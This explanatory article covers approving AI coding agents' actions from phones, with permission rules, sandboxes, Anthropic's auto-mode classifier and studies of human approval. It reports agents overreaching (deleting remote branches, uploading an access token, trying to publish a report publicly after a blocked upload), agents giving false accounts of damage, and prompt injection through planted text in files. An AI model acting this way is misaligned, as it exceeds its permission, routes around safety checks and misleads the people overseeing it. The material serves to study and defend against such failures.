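# Approving and inspecting AI agent work from a phone or browser

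## What it means to approve an agent's work from a phone

Remote approval means permitting, steering and checking an AI agent's work from a device other than the computer it acts on, usually on a phone or in a browser tab. It became a standard feature of coding tools during 2026, and so far mostly programmers have used it.

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. The model only produces text, so a second program turns some of that text into actions. If someone asks a coding agent to repair a failing login test, the model's first output may be a tool call, which is a short structured message that names an operation (run a command) and its arguments (the command itself). The second program runs the command and returns the output to the model, which produces the next call. This cycle repeats until the job ends or something stops it. A session is one continuing run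 of this cycle, with its conversation and its process. The host is the computer where the actions take effect, including any changes to files. The model itself usually runs on a vendor's servers.

Four coding agents will come up often: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Copilot CLI from GitHub, and the agent in Cursor, a code editor. Programmers often start the first three from a terminal, the text window where they type commands.

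### The path of one request

Many tool calls run immediately without approval, but others wait for a person. Suppose the agent has fixed the login test and its next call is `git push`, which would send the changes from a laptop to the team's shared code repository. The program on the host holds the call without running it and shows an approval request in the terminal. Because the person has gone out, it also sends the request to their phone.

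A laptop on a home or office network normally accepts no connections from outside, so the question has to reach the phone through an intermediary. Claude Code makes only outbound requests. The session registers with Anthropic's servers and polls them for work, and the servers pass messages between the session and the phone. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) describes a relay that serves the same purpose for Codex. Smaller tools can use a third party's service as the intermediary. Codeep's *v3.0.0* (2026), the release notes for a smaller coding tool, describes a program that polls a bot on the messaging app Telegram, so the user has no server to run.

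The person taps "allow", and the answer returns by the same route. If the request is open in both the terminal and the phone, Codeep accepts the first answer. Answering in either place removes the prompt from the other, and a late tap has no effect. Once the command is approved, the host runs it with the host's own files, credentials and network access. The output goes to the model, with a copy to the phone. If the person refuses, the command doesn't run, and the model has to find another way or stop.

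The phone sends prompts, approvals and follow-up messages, while the shell commands run on the host, according to OpenAI's *Remote connections*. Approving a command from the phone therefore affects a machine that the person cannot see at that moment.

### Permitting, steering and inspecting

GitHub's *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* (2026) lists what a user can do from the phone: approve or deny permission requests, answer the agent's questions, send or queue a new instruction, edit a plan before work starts, and stop the session. The list groups tasks that demand rather different things of the user.

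Permitting happens before the agent acts. A person decides only whether a particular command may run, and the agent waits for the answer. A mistaken approval takes effect immediately, and some effects, such as a sent email, cannot be undone.

Steering changes the direction of the work. OpenAI's example is a commuter whose agent, partway through restructuring some code, has found two viable approaches and needs the commuter to choose. Neither is dangerous, and a poor choice mostly means redoing some work. But the commuter has to understand the trade-off between them, and an "allow" button doesn't explain it.

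Inspecting happens after the agent has done the work. The person reads the diff (a record of which lines changed), the test results and perhaps a screenshot, and judges whether the work is good. This takes the most reading, but it is often the easiest job to put off. Finished work can wait until the person is at a desk, though this loses some time, whereas an agent in the middle of a task cannot continue until someone answers its permission request.

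These jobs overlap in one place, Cursor's iPhone app, where the user can both read a pull request (a proposal to add a set of changes to the shared code) and merge it. The user inspects the changes by reading them and gives permission by tapping "merge". That may well be the most consequential permission of the session, even though it looks like the last step of a review.

### Where the session runs

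In the first of the two main arrangements, the phone connects to a session on the user's own machine. The agent has access to everything the user has there, including local files, local tools and unfinished work, but it depends on that machine. If a Mac running Codex sleeps, loses its network or closes the app, remote access stops until the Mac is back, so OpenAI advises users to keep it plugged in. Claude Code reconnects automatically after a laptop wakes. While the connection is down, the app shows a message that it has lost contact, and Anthropic warns that the user cannot tell from this message whether the agent is still working.

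When an agent runs locally, execution and the complete files stay on the host, but excerpts of those files leave it whenever the agent reads, prints or changes something. The Decoder reported that no data moves to the cloud in Anthropic's version, but Anthropic says that while the phone connection is on, it stores the session transcript on its servers, including the user's messages, the model's responses and the tool activity. This keeps the devices in sync and lets the session resume after a dropped connection. Organisations that have arranged for Anthropic to retain none of their data cannot switch the feature on. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Remote GA* (2026), a developer's setup guide, says that source code and keys never leave the host when using Codex, but OpenAI lists terminal output and diffs, which contain source code, among the things sent to the phone.

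In the second arrangement, the session runs in the cloud, on a virtual machine that the vendor usually provides, and the phone is another screen for it. The code has to be copied to that machine first. According to Product Compass' *Cursor Remote Control*, Cursor's cloud agents work on a clone of the repository, so they can't access uncommitted changes, services running on the laptop or files outside the repository. But the laptop can be shut, several agents can run at once, and the result comes back as a branch or a pull request.

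Where the agent runs also affects what the person has to approve. On the phone, Anthropic offers Manual mode, which stops most often for approval, for sessions on the user's own machine but not for cloud sessions. Anthropic doesn't explain why on that page, but one plausible reason is that a mistake inside an isolated machine does less harm than the same mistake on a laptop full of credentials. If so, a person using a cloud session decides on the finished change rather than on individual commands.

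Cursor's documentation describes a design in between, in which the agent loop (the cycle of model output and tool calls) runs in Cursor's cloud, while every command, file edit and test runs on the user's computer. The computer sends the cloud only tool results and the context the model needs. But in the changelog for its October 2026 release, Cursor writes that the agent keeps running on the user's computer during remote control. Product Compass, whose writer makes a competing tool, noticed the mismatch and treats the changelog as a shorter description of the same design. Alternatively, the release may have changed the design and left the documentation out of date, since Cursor adds in the changelog that the feature no longer depends on cloud agents. The difference matters little to someone approving a command, which runs on their computer either way, but it matters more to someone who wants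 to know what Cursor receives.

Users also have trouble with these distinctions. In *Cursor Mobile App for iOS*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one person could start new chats on a computer from the phone but could not find the chats already open there, and another asked why remote control required access to a GitHub repository. The confusion matters because a command that deletes a directory may be trivial on a disposable virtual machine but ruinous on a laptop, and the phone can show the same words in both cases.

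### How the feature spread, and why

Programmers connected coding agents to their phones before vendors offered a way to do it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic just released a mobile version of Claude Code* (2026) describes custom connections that worked but were brittle and tended to time out. *胡彦斌，你以后Vibe Coding不用抱电脑了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that people first handled approvals through messengers such as Feishu and Telegram, then found that a chat window holds too little information.

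Anthropic had offered Claude Code sessions in its cloud since 2025. On 24 February 2026 it released Remote Control, which gives remote access to local sessions, as a research preview for Max subscribers; ASCII.jp (2026) reproduces the product manager's announcement. GitHub released a similar feature on 13 April (*Remote control CLI sessions on web and mobile in public preview*, 2026) and made it generally available on 18 May. OpenAI added Codex to the ChatGPT mobile app on 14 May, at first only for Macs. By 10 July, Vaughan described it as generally available, with Windows included.

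*Cursor launches an iOS app that lets developers run coding agents* (The Next Web, 2026) dates the release of Cursor's iPhone app to 29 June 2026. The company's announcement, *Build from anywhere with Cursor for iOS* (Brauchli, Mukherjee and Niparko), already included control of agents on the user's own computer, although Product Compass says that feature first shipped on 28 July. On 6 October, Cursor turned remote control on by default for everyone except Enterprise organisations. The user's computers now appear in the app automatically, and the user approves one pairing request on the computer. Codeep had brought phone approval to Linux and Windows on 28 August, and by early November Product Compass also reported that Google had a remote control for sessions in its Antigravity app.

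This rush came about because the work got longer. Birchtree's *Workbench is the best developer tool I've ever made (in beta now)* recalls that a year earlier, developers asked for a small change and approved it more or less line by line. Now a request can take minutes or hours, the agent splits it among sub-agents, and many developers have several projects going. They don't want to sit and watch all that. *Antimatter*, which announces a home-made phone companion for Antigravity, complains that developers are stuck at their desks because a run of several hours might need an answer, an approval or a cancellation at any moment. Brauchli and colleagues mention people who carry their laptops around half-open to keep the agent running.

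An agent that stops for permission stays stopped until someone answers. Claude Code keeps the request open until then, and Codeep's developer writes that a run waits for as long as the person is gone. Suppose an agent starts a two-hour job and reaches its first permission request after four minutes, just after its user has left for lunch. The user comes back two hours later to four minutes of work. Approving the request by phone from the restaurant would have avoided nearly all of the delay.

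Almost everyone who describes the problem of agents waiting for approval sells or builds a remedy for it, and none of them reports how much time agents spend waiting. Still, an agent that needs a person's approval has to wait if that person is away, and the person is more likely to be away during a longer run. The problem extends beyond code. Huxiu's examples of moments that call for a person include approving a payment and sending a message.

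### Little context on a small display

Complex work used to be impractical on a phone because the screen was small and typing was awkward. In Huxiu's optimistic view, that objection no longer applies if the agent produces the work and the person only decides and approves, so the phone becomes the natural console.

Typing matters less when approving an agent's work from a phone, but the decision still requires reading, which a small screen also limits. Willison tried Anthropic's feature the day after its release and had to approve every new action (*Claude Code Remote Control*, 2026). When he asked for a song, the screen showed a script in AppleScript, Apple's automation language, that opened the music app, searched the library and played the first match. The script was harmless, but a person who does not read AppleScript would have had to take that on trust, and the next script might be longer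 and do something else.

Until version 3.0.0, Codeep's approval request showed only the name of the program and left out its arguments. A user approving `git status`, which only reports the state of a project, saw just `git`, and would have seen the same for a command that overwrites the shared history. The developer fixed the bug and described it as the one thing an approval gate must not do.

The harder problem is that the person may lack the context to judge a request. By the time it arrives, the agent may have read dozens of files and run the tests several times. The person may have seen none of this, may have started the task hours ago, and may have three other sessions open. The phone does not always have the history either. Anthropic notes that if someone switches to another conversation at the terminal, the connected device receives the new messages but not the earlier part of that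 conversation. The person can still answer quickly, and repeated harmless requests make a quick "yes" a habit.

On the day Codex became available on phones, Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* cautioned that approving agents on a small screen while multitasking could lead to more errors. In *How to remote control ChatGPT Codex from your phone*, Collins pushed a redesigned interface to GitHub from his phone, then advised readers to give a real project more than a cursory look. Both warnings are sensible and come from people who tried or watched the products, but neither is backed by a count of errors.

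Approvals are also moving to smaller screens. Sesh's *Remote control for every coding agent* advertises an "allow" button on the lock screen, which works without unlocking the phone, and another on the Apple Watch. At a desk, a person who doubts a command can open the file it would change or look up an unfamiliar option. Cursor's phone app has no file browser, editor or terminal, and a watch has room for little more than the question and two buttons.

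## Choosing which actions wait for a person

Each request sent to the phone leaves its owner with less attention for the next, so whoever sets up an agent has to decide which actions should wait for a person, which can run at once, and which should never run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen prompted the user before certain actions, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 let users write rules in advance. Many products combined these methods.

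An agent that is trying to help can still do harm by overreaching, which means taking actions beyond the task the person set. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news article, summarises a study of about 7,500 test runs with four coding products. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI went beyond the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before it continues. Asking first probably explains part of that gap, though the products also differ in other ways.

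### Asking every time

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to ask a person before nearly every action. Claude Code's Manual mode does this for most file edits, shell commands and network use. But Wang and colleagues point out that a single instruction to restructure a login module can trigger dozens of requests, each interrupting the person's own work.

The likely result is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many similar, mostly harmless requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts; the company's earlier engineering post reported 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but a perfectly attentive person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

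Many people turn off some or all of the prompts. Sixty-two per cent of Claude Code users have either clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode, so almost nothing in them waits for approval, even if the original policy was to ask about everything.

### Rules written in advance

A permission rule sets in advance how the program handles a type of action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual order of checks. The program first looks for a deny rule, which blocks the action whatever else applies. It then looks for an allow rule, which lets the action run. If neither rule matches, a person decides. Claude Code also has ask rules, which require an approval prompt even in modes that otherwise skip it, and its deny rules apply in every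 mode.

A rule gives the same answer to the same request every time. If a user allows the agent to read files in one project folder, the program can check exactly whether each requested file is in that folder, without judging whether the file is relevant to the task.

A rule matches the text of a command, which may reveal little about what the command does. A user who is tired of approving Python scripts may allow every command that begins with `python`. But a Python script can delete or upload files, so this rule permits almost anything. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have nearly equivalent rules for Python, Node or similar interpreters.

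Permissions also tend to grow, because each "always allow" widens what the agent may do and few people go back to narrow it. Sometimes the app doesn't let them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke a session's access to a folder once the user had granted it. Older sessions kept their permissions when reopened. Only six of the 21 research proposals they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

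Good rules are also hard to write. Wang and colleagues cite a system that used a language model to draft the rules and found only about 71% of those needed. Many people instead put plain-language instructions, such as "never touch the production database", in a file that the agent reads. No separate program enforces these instructions, so they work only if the agent follows them.

### Limiting what a command can reach

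A sandbox restricts what a command can touch when it runs, regardless of what anyone approved. It might let the agent write only inside the project folder and block all network access. Huang and Zhou describe layers of such limits, starting with the single process and extending to files, the network, the rate of calls to outside services and a spending cap. This spares people the fatigue of judging each command. Codex can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage the agent can do.

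A sandbox works until the job needs something outside it. A test may have to download a package, and a finished change has to leave the machine. Each exception has to be configured and weakens the sandbox. Anthropic calls its own sandbox safe but high-maintenance. A boundary can also be too wide from the start. Wang and colleagues attribute the July 2025 loss of a production database on Replit, a coding product, to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during development.

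A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it. An agent confined to the project folder can still destroy a day of unsaved changes there. If the sandbox permits uploads to one website, the agent can upload the source code there as easily as a bug report.

### A model as reviewer

Auto mode in Claude Code hands most approvals to a classifier, a separate model that judges actions before they run. File reads and searches skip the classifier because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skip it because version control can reverse them. Shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier unless a narrow allow rule covers them. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as a blanket allow rule for Python, because they would let the riskiest commands run without review.

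The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons through the case before deciding again. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier towards approval. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because these could contain hostile instructions planted in a web page or file. More than twenty default rules define what the classifier should block, including irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, disabling logs and skipping review on shared systems. By default,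 only the working folder and the repository's configured remote copies count as internal, but organisations can add their own storage and domains.

When the classifier blocks an action, the person gets no notification on their phone. The agent gets the reason and usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the person was asked what to do next.

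The classifier's main weakness is in judging whether the user has agreed to an action. Anthropic reports in its engineering post that, in a test on 52 real cases of overreach, an earlier version let through about nine (17%). In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had flagged the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it could wrongly treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

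Tests with deliberate attacks give mixed evidence on how much the classifier helps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which planted text was meant to hijack the agent. No attack succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with every permission check off, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and shows little about the classifier.

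Michael and Roesner object more broadly that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or an automated reviewer that users can barely inspect or control. The settings can also be misleading. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had chosen "Needs approval", and its later explanation was that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

Auto mode has nevertheless gone from an experiment to the default within a year. It began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and became generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. From version 2.1.283, it is the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, according to *Permission modes*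 in Anthropic's product documentation. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would make auto mode the default a week later for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team.

Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and for scripted runs with nobody at the keyboard. In those runs, it denies any call that needs approval unless someone arranged the approval beforehand. Users who had already chosen another default keep it unless they accept an offer to switch.

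In April, Wang and colleagues found no production system that used a model to check actions against the user's intention, and they took this as evidence that human participation was the more reliable foundation. That finding was soon out of date, but their underlying argument has held up better. They argued that a user's intention may depend on things that appear nowhere in the prompt, which no model can recover. The classifier's mistakes about consent are examples of this problem.

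### Approving the plan

A person can also approve the whole plan before the agent changes anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a proposal, but doesn't edit the source code. The person then approves the plan or chooses "No, keep planning" and says what to change.

Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. More people can judge a plan, because someone who can't read a shell command can still see that the agent intends to replace the whole login library when they wanted one test fixed. Reviewers also have one plan to read instead of perhaps forty commands.

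The two rejection rates measure different things, though. Rejecting a plan has little downside, because the agent revises it, and a person may reject one because they prefer another approach. The 39% rejection rate is decent evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't show how often they would notice a dangerous step in one.

The larger weakness is that approving a plan doesn't confine the agent to it. When a person approves a plan, Claude Code switches the session to the mode they chose with it, and that mode governs what runs next. If one step is "remove unused accounts", the agent still has to work out which accounts are unused, and the person has approved the step without seeing that list. Someone could also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab normally changes the mode but approves the plan when one is waiting for approval.

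Approving a plan is still worth two minutes for someone about to leave their desk. They can settle the direction on a larger screen and will have fewer questions to answer on their phone.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous permission requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. No dangerous command ever ran. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what.

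People refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, because even the fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands, the prompts may have given too little information, or they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The last possibility seriously limits how far the result applies to real work, because people looking after their own company's database have more reason to be careful than paid testers in an artificial project.

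The study has other limits. Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default when it published the figures, so it had an interest in the outcome. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results give a group average but little information about any one reviewer. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap, and people who had answered 50 prompts by then may already have been faster clickers. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false alarm rate comes from different data and an earlier version of the classifier.

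Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as the earlier result, but users chose their own modes, a model graded the harm, and careless users may have preferred one mode.

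This evidence makes it hard to defend a design whose safety depends on someone reading the sixtieth prompt of the day as carefully as the first. It doesn't give a reliable figure for how often working programmers miss dangerous commands.

### Adding a person to the classifier

If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands, having a person check as well might catch some of them. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of this. It reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked six that the classifier had allowed.

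| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If a person had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the combined system would have blocked 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, raising the block rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. That person would also have had to read all the harmless requests the classifier let through.

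The testers caught only six of the commands the classifier missed. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. They caught fewer because the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch. Presumably these commands looked the most ordinary.

If the classifier passed every suspicious command to a person instead of blocking it, the system would, on these figures, let most dangerous commands through. People had approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, about 85%. If they answered the escalated requests the same way, the system would stop only 137 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13%, which is slightly worse than the testers did with no classifier.

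The testers saw ordinary prompts and weren't told that a classifier had flagged the actions. A clear warning would surely have changed some answers, though the study doesn't show how many. Still, the results give a strong reason to make an escalated request look different from a routine one. A designer can put the warning at the top and make refusal the default, or keep the action blocked unless the person takes extra steps to lift the block. Auto mode takes the second approach for sending code or secrets outside. The user can't approve such an action from within auto mode and has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

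Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row, when the agent has just made three attempts at something the classifier rated as dangerous. If the next prompt looks like any other, the person is likely to approve it.

A second opinion from a person should be worth more than 5% when the question is what the user meant, as it often is in real overreach. The user knows this better than any classifier. The testers had no such private knowledge to help them judge the planted commands, which were dangerous in themselves. A request such as "You asked me to clean up the PR. Did you mean that I should overwrite the shared history?" draws on the user's knowledge in a way that a bare command doesn't.

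### Rules that leave the decision open

Most people who will use agents don't write software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry each supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and banking. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

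The participants used one of three arrangements. One group approved or refused each action individually. For the second group, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant for a decision. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Participants | Requests per person | Overreach blocked |
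|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows or escalates | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | about 40% (97 of 245) |

The user-written rules did worst. After correction for multiple comparisons, they were significantly worse than per-action approval but not significantly worse than automated review. The agent completed nearly all the necessary actions in every group, so the better results did not come from refusing everything.

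Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, so most overreach came back to them as a request during the day. They approved two-thirds of those requests. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

"Ask" was a reasonable choice at the time. The participants didn't know what the agent would try, and three of the four categories were broad enough to include both useful and unwanted actions. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride they needed, while "always allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass too.

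That doesn't fully explain people's choices. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach in that category, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". "Ask" probably feels like the cautious middle option, but it postpones the decision until the person is busier and the request looks helpful. Participants in all three groups reported feeling well in control, including the group where the most overreach went through.

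The study took about eleven minutes per person, and no real money was at stake. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, though the original sample alone gave a similar result. "Overreach" here means only that the task hadn't called for the action, so it includes calling the airport to confirm the flight, which almost everyone allowed and which seems to do little harm.

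Automated review beat human approval by a wide margin in Anthropic's experiment and blocked slightly less than human approval in Yan's, but the two reviewers had different powers. Anthropic's classifier could block actions, while Yan's model could only allow them or pass them to a person. Yan's model escalated all seven overreach actions, along with three actions that the task required, but people then approved 46% of the overreach. Yan's study therefore tested something close to the escalation design whose results we could only estimate from Anthropic's figures, and in both cases the weakness was human approval.

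People also blocked more of the bad actions in Yan's study, over half compared with about one in seven in Anthropic's. Yan's participants read at most 18 plain descriptions that named the recipient or the amount, and seven of these involved overreach. Anthropic's testers read technical commands, with one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones. People seem to do much better when requests are few, readable and often worth refusing. Neither study varied these conditions separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

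Programmers also wrote permissions so broad that they let nearly everything through, while Yan's participants wrote rules that settled almost nothing. The remedy for both is a narrower rule, such as permission to email one colleague or push to one branch.

### Sorting the actions

A designer can largely decide which actions should wait for a person by asking three things about each kind of action: whether someone can undo it, whether it reaches outside the user's own environment, and how much a delay would matter. Huang and Zhou sort actions by reversibility and by how much damage a mistake would do. Whether an action reaches outside the user's environment is a practical stand-in for damage, since an action that affects other people, money or a public website is usually harder to contain.

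Decisions about which actions wait for a person should start from the actions' effects. The same `git push` that is routine for the team's private repository is a leak if it goes to a public one. Tool names are a poor guide to these effects. Yan tested a model that labelled tools by consequence, using their names, descriptions and input formats. Under a simulated "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

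A reversible action that affects only the agent's own environment should run without asking for approval, and the person can inspect the result later. If an action there can't be undone, saving a copy first often makes it reversible. For reversible actions that reach outside that environment, a narrow rule can allow those with a known destination, and an automated reviewer can check the rest. Yan also suggests giving the person a short countdown to cancel a reversible action, or an undo button afterwards. An irreversible action that reaches outside should wait for a person or never run.

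The harm a delay would cause is the last factor to consider, because urgency doesn't make an action any safer. It does affect when the person should decide. If a delay would do little harm, the agent can prepare the action, leave the request open and work on something else. Otherwise, the person should decide beforehand, in the plan or in a narrow rule, so that they don't have to judge an urgent request while half asleep.

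| Action | Can someone undo it? | Does it reach outside? | Cost of waiting | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | Yes | No | High, because it happens constantly | Run it and inspect later |
| Discard unsaved changes | No | No | Low | Save a copy, then run it |
| Push to the task's own branch | Mostly | Yes, to a known place | Moderate | Allow by a narrow rule |
| Undo a faulty release at night | Usually | Yes | High | Decide beforehand |
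| Email a customer | No | Yes | Usually low | Draft it, then wait |
| Publish private code | No | Yes | Low | Never |

Consumer products have begun to set similar limits. Inc. Russia reports that Claude Duet, an assistant app Anthropic introduced on 21 October 2026, reads and drafts on its own but waits for the user's approval before it sends a message, pays, signs a document or deletes anything. It won't trade securities or move money between accounts even if the user approves. Ruling these actions out is sensible, since one careless tap could be very expensive and few people will want to do them through an assistant.

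High-stakes changes to live systems should wait for a person even when auto mode is on. Anthropic still recommends that people review these changes themselves. In Claude Code, an ask rule can make such actions wait for approval.

It helps to test the sorting rules before relying on them. Claude Ship, a beta service from Anthropic, approves routine code changes under a policy file the team writes and sends riskier ones to a person. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic advises most customers to begin in observe-only mode. A team can do the same with its own rules by logging for a week which actions would have run, waited or failed. If thirty requests a day would have gone to someone's phone and only one was worth reading, the rules need more work before the team turns them on.

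## Writing an approval request that fits a phone

Good rules may reduce approval requests to a handful a day, but each one must still give someone on a train or in a queue enough information to decide. They need to know what they originally allowed, exactly what will happen if they approve, which earlier steps change the meaning of the action, and whether anyone can undo it.

Programmers already look for most of this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Two-thirds were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 81% were more likely to grant one with clearly bounded access. Three-quarters checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and interviewees also cared whether they could recover from a mistake. But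 only 48% said they read requests carefully, while a third said they skimmed them and a fifth said they approved by default.

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without much scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A command can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code they review later. Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

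### Why a raw command fails

The usual permission prompt shows the command the agent wants to run. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, mostly GitHub issues, of coding agents damaging, losing or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approving each one, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. Some reports fall into both groups.

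These figures don't show how often approval fails, because people rarely post when nothing goes wrong and 83 of the reports describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The collection is more useful for showing how prompts fail.

Some commands are hard to read, such as a long line that chains several operations together. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation, but approving it lets the script do whatever its author wrote. Zhong and colleagues also describe an agent that runs `cargo build`, the standard command for compiling a Rust project. If the project depends on a malicious package, the build can read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines, and change their terminal settings. Even someone who understands `cargo build` well could not tell this from the approval prompt.

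An agent's explanation of its command helps the user understand the purpose, but it is weak evidence of what the command will do. In 68% of the damage reports where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. The program on the host should therefore fill in whatever it can check itself, such as the full path of a file, the recipient of a message, or whether a backup exists.

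A dry run, which prepares an action but stops before making any external changes, can add detail to the request. *Human Approval Is a Product, Not a Button* (Talvinder, 2026), an opinion essay by a developer of such systems, contrasts a vague request to approve an integration with one that a person can judge because it lists three messages, their recipients and their content.

Zhong and colleagues built a similar experimental system for files, called YoloFS. It lets a command run but holds its changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user can then see which files changed instead of working them out from the command. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

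Holding back an agent's changes doesn't protect secrets, because reading a password can't be undone. YoloFS therefore stops and asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file. The question "Read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`?" fits on a phone, and a user who knows that this file holds their private key can answer it without knowing which command caused it.

The reports also show why a request should explain how to undo an action. Where the outcome is known, 31% of cases were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved loss that was at least partly permanent. Deleting a file can fall anywhere in this range, depending on whether a copy exists. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that a prompt state whether the user can reverse an action and how. "Git has this version" or "No copy exists" is more useful than a general warning about deletion.

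### When the danger lies in an earlier step

A request can state the next action clearly and still mislead. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user has an agent reconcile the invoices from several suppliers and then report to an outside auditor, who may receive "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

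The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. But sending the file breaks the user's instruction because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier. The researchers call this a cumulative authorization failure. Showing the recipient in larger type would help the user catch a transfer to a stranger, but not this kind of failure.

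Their remedy is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen that connects the pending action to the relevant history. It follows four design principles:

| Principle | What the reviewer sees in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent | The original restriction, word for word |
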